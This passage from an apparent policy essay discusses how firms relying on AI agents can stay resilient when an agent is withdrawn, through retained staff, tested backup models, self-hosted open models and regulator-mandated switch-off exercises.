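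Firms that have grown with agents can't expect to go back to doing everything by hand. The software company would struggle to handle three times its old volume with its old methods, and an accountancy firm might too. The accountancy firm could decide in advance which work must continue, such as wages, taxes and payments to suppliers who would otherwise stop delivering. If this is a fifth of the total, one clerk can keep the firm going, whereas doing all the work by hand would take five. The software company could similarly make sure that at least one person understands each essential part of the code, including the parts that agents wrote.

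A backup supplier helps with ordinary failures if the firm has tried it beforehand. The firm would need to keep its instructions and records in a form another model can use, and occasionally run some real work through that model. A small firm can't gather enough evidence by itself, so customers of the same product would have to pool their results. After an emergency switch, the firm could lower its payment limit until the new assistant had a record of its own, and have the clerk approve each payment in the meantime, which again requires a clerk who would recognise a wrong payment.

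Older agents could serve as backups too. When Fable 5 disappeared, users switched to a weaker model with known faults, a much smaller step than giving up agents. But developers would have to keep such models available, and OpenAI is retiring the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after about 16 months. A firm could instead run an open model on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off. Nobody could then recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous, so this is easier to justify for a weak agent than for a strong one.

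Longer notice helps with commercial disputes and retirements, but a developer that finds a dangerous fault may need to withdraw an agent within the hour. The firm using it then gets no notice and has to rely on the staff and suppliers it kept as backup. Competition makes that backup hard to maintain, because a rival that drops its own saves money every month until something goes wrong. Where a failure would spread beyond the firm, as it would at a bank or a payroll company, regulators could require regular switch-off exercises and refuse wider permissions to firms that can't restore essential work in time.
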